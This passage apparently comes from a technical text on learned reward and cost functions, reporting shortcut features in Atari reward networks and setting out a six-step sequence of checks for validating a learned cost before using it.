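They found another shortcut in Seaquest, an Atari game, where the reward network relied on the score display. In Breakout, it relied on the ball instead, because the displayed score updates one step too late to predict the reward. Although the ball is a sensible feature to use, the Breakout reward was no more useful than the Seaquest one. With the score visible, a policy trained on the learned reward earned 39% of the return from training on the true reward in Breakout and 41% in Seaquest. With the score hidden, it earned 35% in Breakout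 and 58% in Seaquest.

Inspecting a learned cost function is better for identifying possible failures than for predicting how a policy will behave. Doubling every output leaves the best policy unchanged, but a tiny change that reverses the order of the two best states can change the policy completely.

### A sequence of checks

The following checks start with the least demanding. Steps 2 and 6 compare fitted costs. EPIC suits these comparisons better than raw correlation because refits may differ harmlessly in shaping and scale.

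1. Compute the effective sample size during training. A low value shows that a few trajectories determined the cost updates, but a high value can mislead.
2. Refit the cost with another proposal distribution. Exact likelihood doesn't depend on the proposal, so a large change indicates too few samples, a missing log q correction or, for a classifier, a misspecified model.
3. Train a new policy from scratch on the finished cost. If it behaves badly, compare its average learned cost with that of the demonstrations. A higher cost than the demonstrations' shows that the policy training failed, because behaviour with a lower cost was available. A lower one shows that the cost favours the wrong behaviour.
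4. Change the starting states, then the dynamics. Shaping is harmless under new starting states, so a failure there points to poor coverage. A failure only under new dynamics suggests that the cost has absorbed facts about the old environment.
5. Search for cheap trajectories that are plainly wrong, using several optimisers and starting points, and have people look at the results. Finding one, like trajectory E or the Mirage spot, shows that the samples missed a low-cost region. The trajectory can then serve as a negative sample in the next fit.
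6. Refit on other demonstrations, ideally from other people or places. Disagreement between random halves of one dataset indicates too little data. Disagreement between groups may mean that they have different objectives, make different mistakes or face different dynamics.

Refits can agree with each other and still share an error. In Villin and colleagues' experiments, every reward learned from one environment had the same blind spots, no matter how many demonstrations it was trained on.

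The evidence needed depends on the learned cost's intended use. Ranking trajectories close to the demonstrations requires the least evidence. An adequate effective sample size and stable refits support this use, and comparing pairs of held-out trajectories can test it directly.

Using a learned cost to guide a new policy also requires successfully training a policy on it from scratch and searching thoroughly for mistakes to which it assigns a low cost. If the policy will face new conditions, the test environments should include them. The grid reward worked in two environments but would have failed in a third. For language models, the equivalent test is to train a fresh copy of the model and evaluate it on new prompts.

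Claims about what the demonstrator values need the most evidence, because a learned cost can produce useful behaviour for the wrong reasons. The best test is to compare the cost's predictions with new demonstrations collected under changed dynamics. After the roadworks in the previous section, the true cost predicts that 88% of drivers turn left and the shaped cost predicts 50%, so 20 new trips would usually be enough to distinguish the two costs. Even if the 88% prediction is accurate, it doesn't show whether the other 12% turned right by mistake or for a reason.
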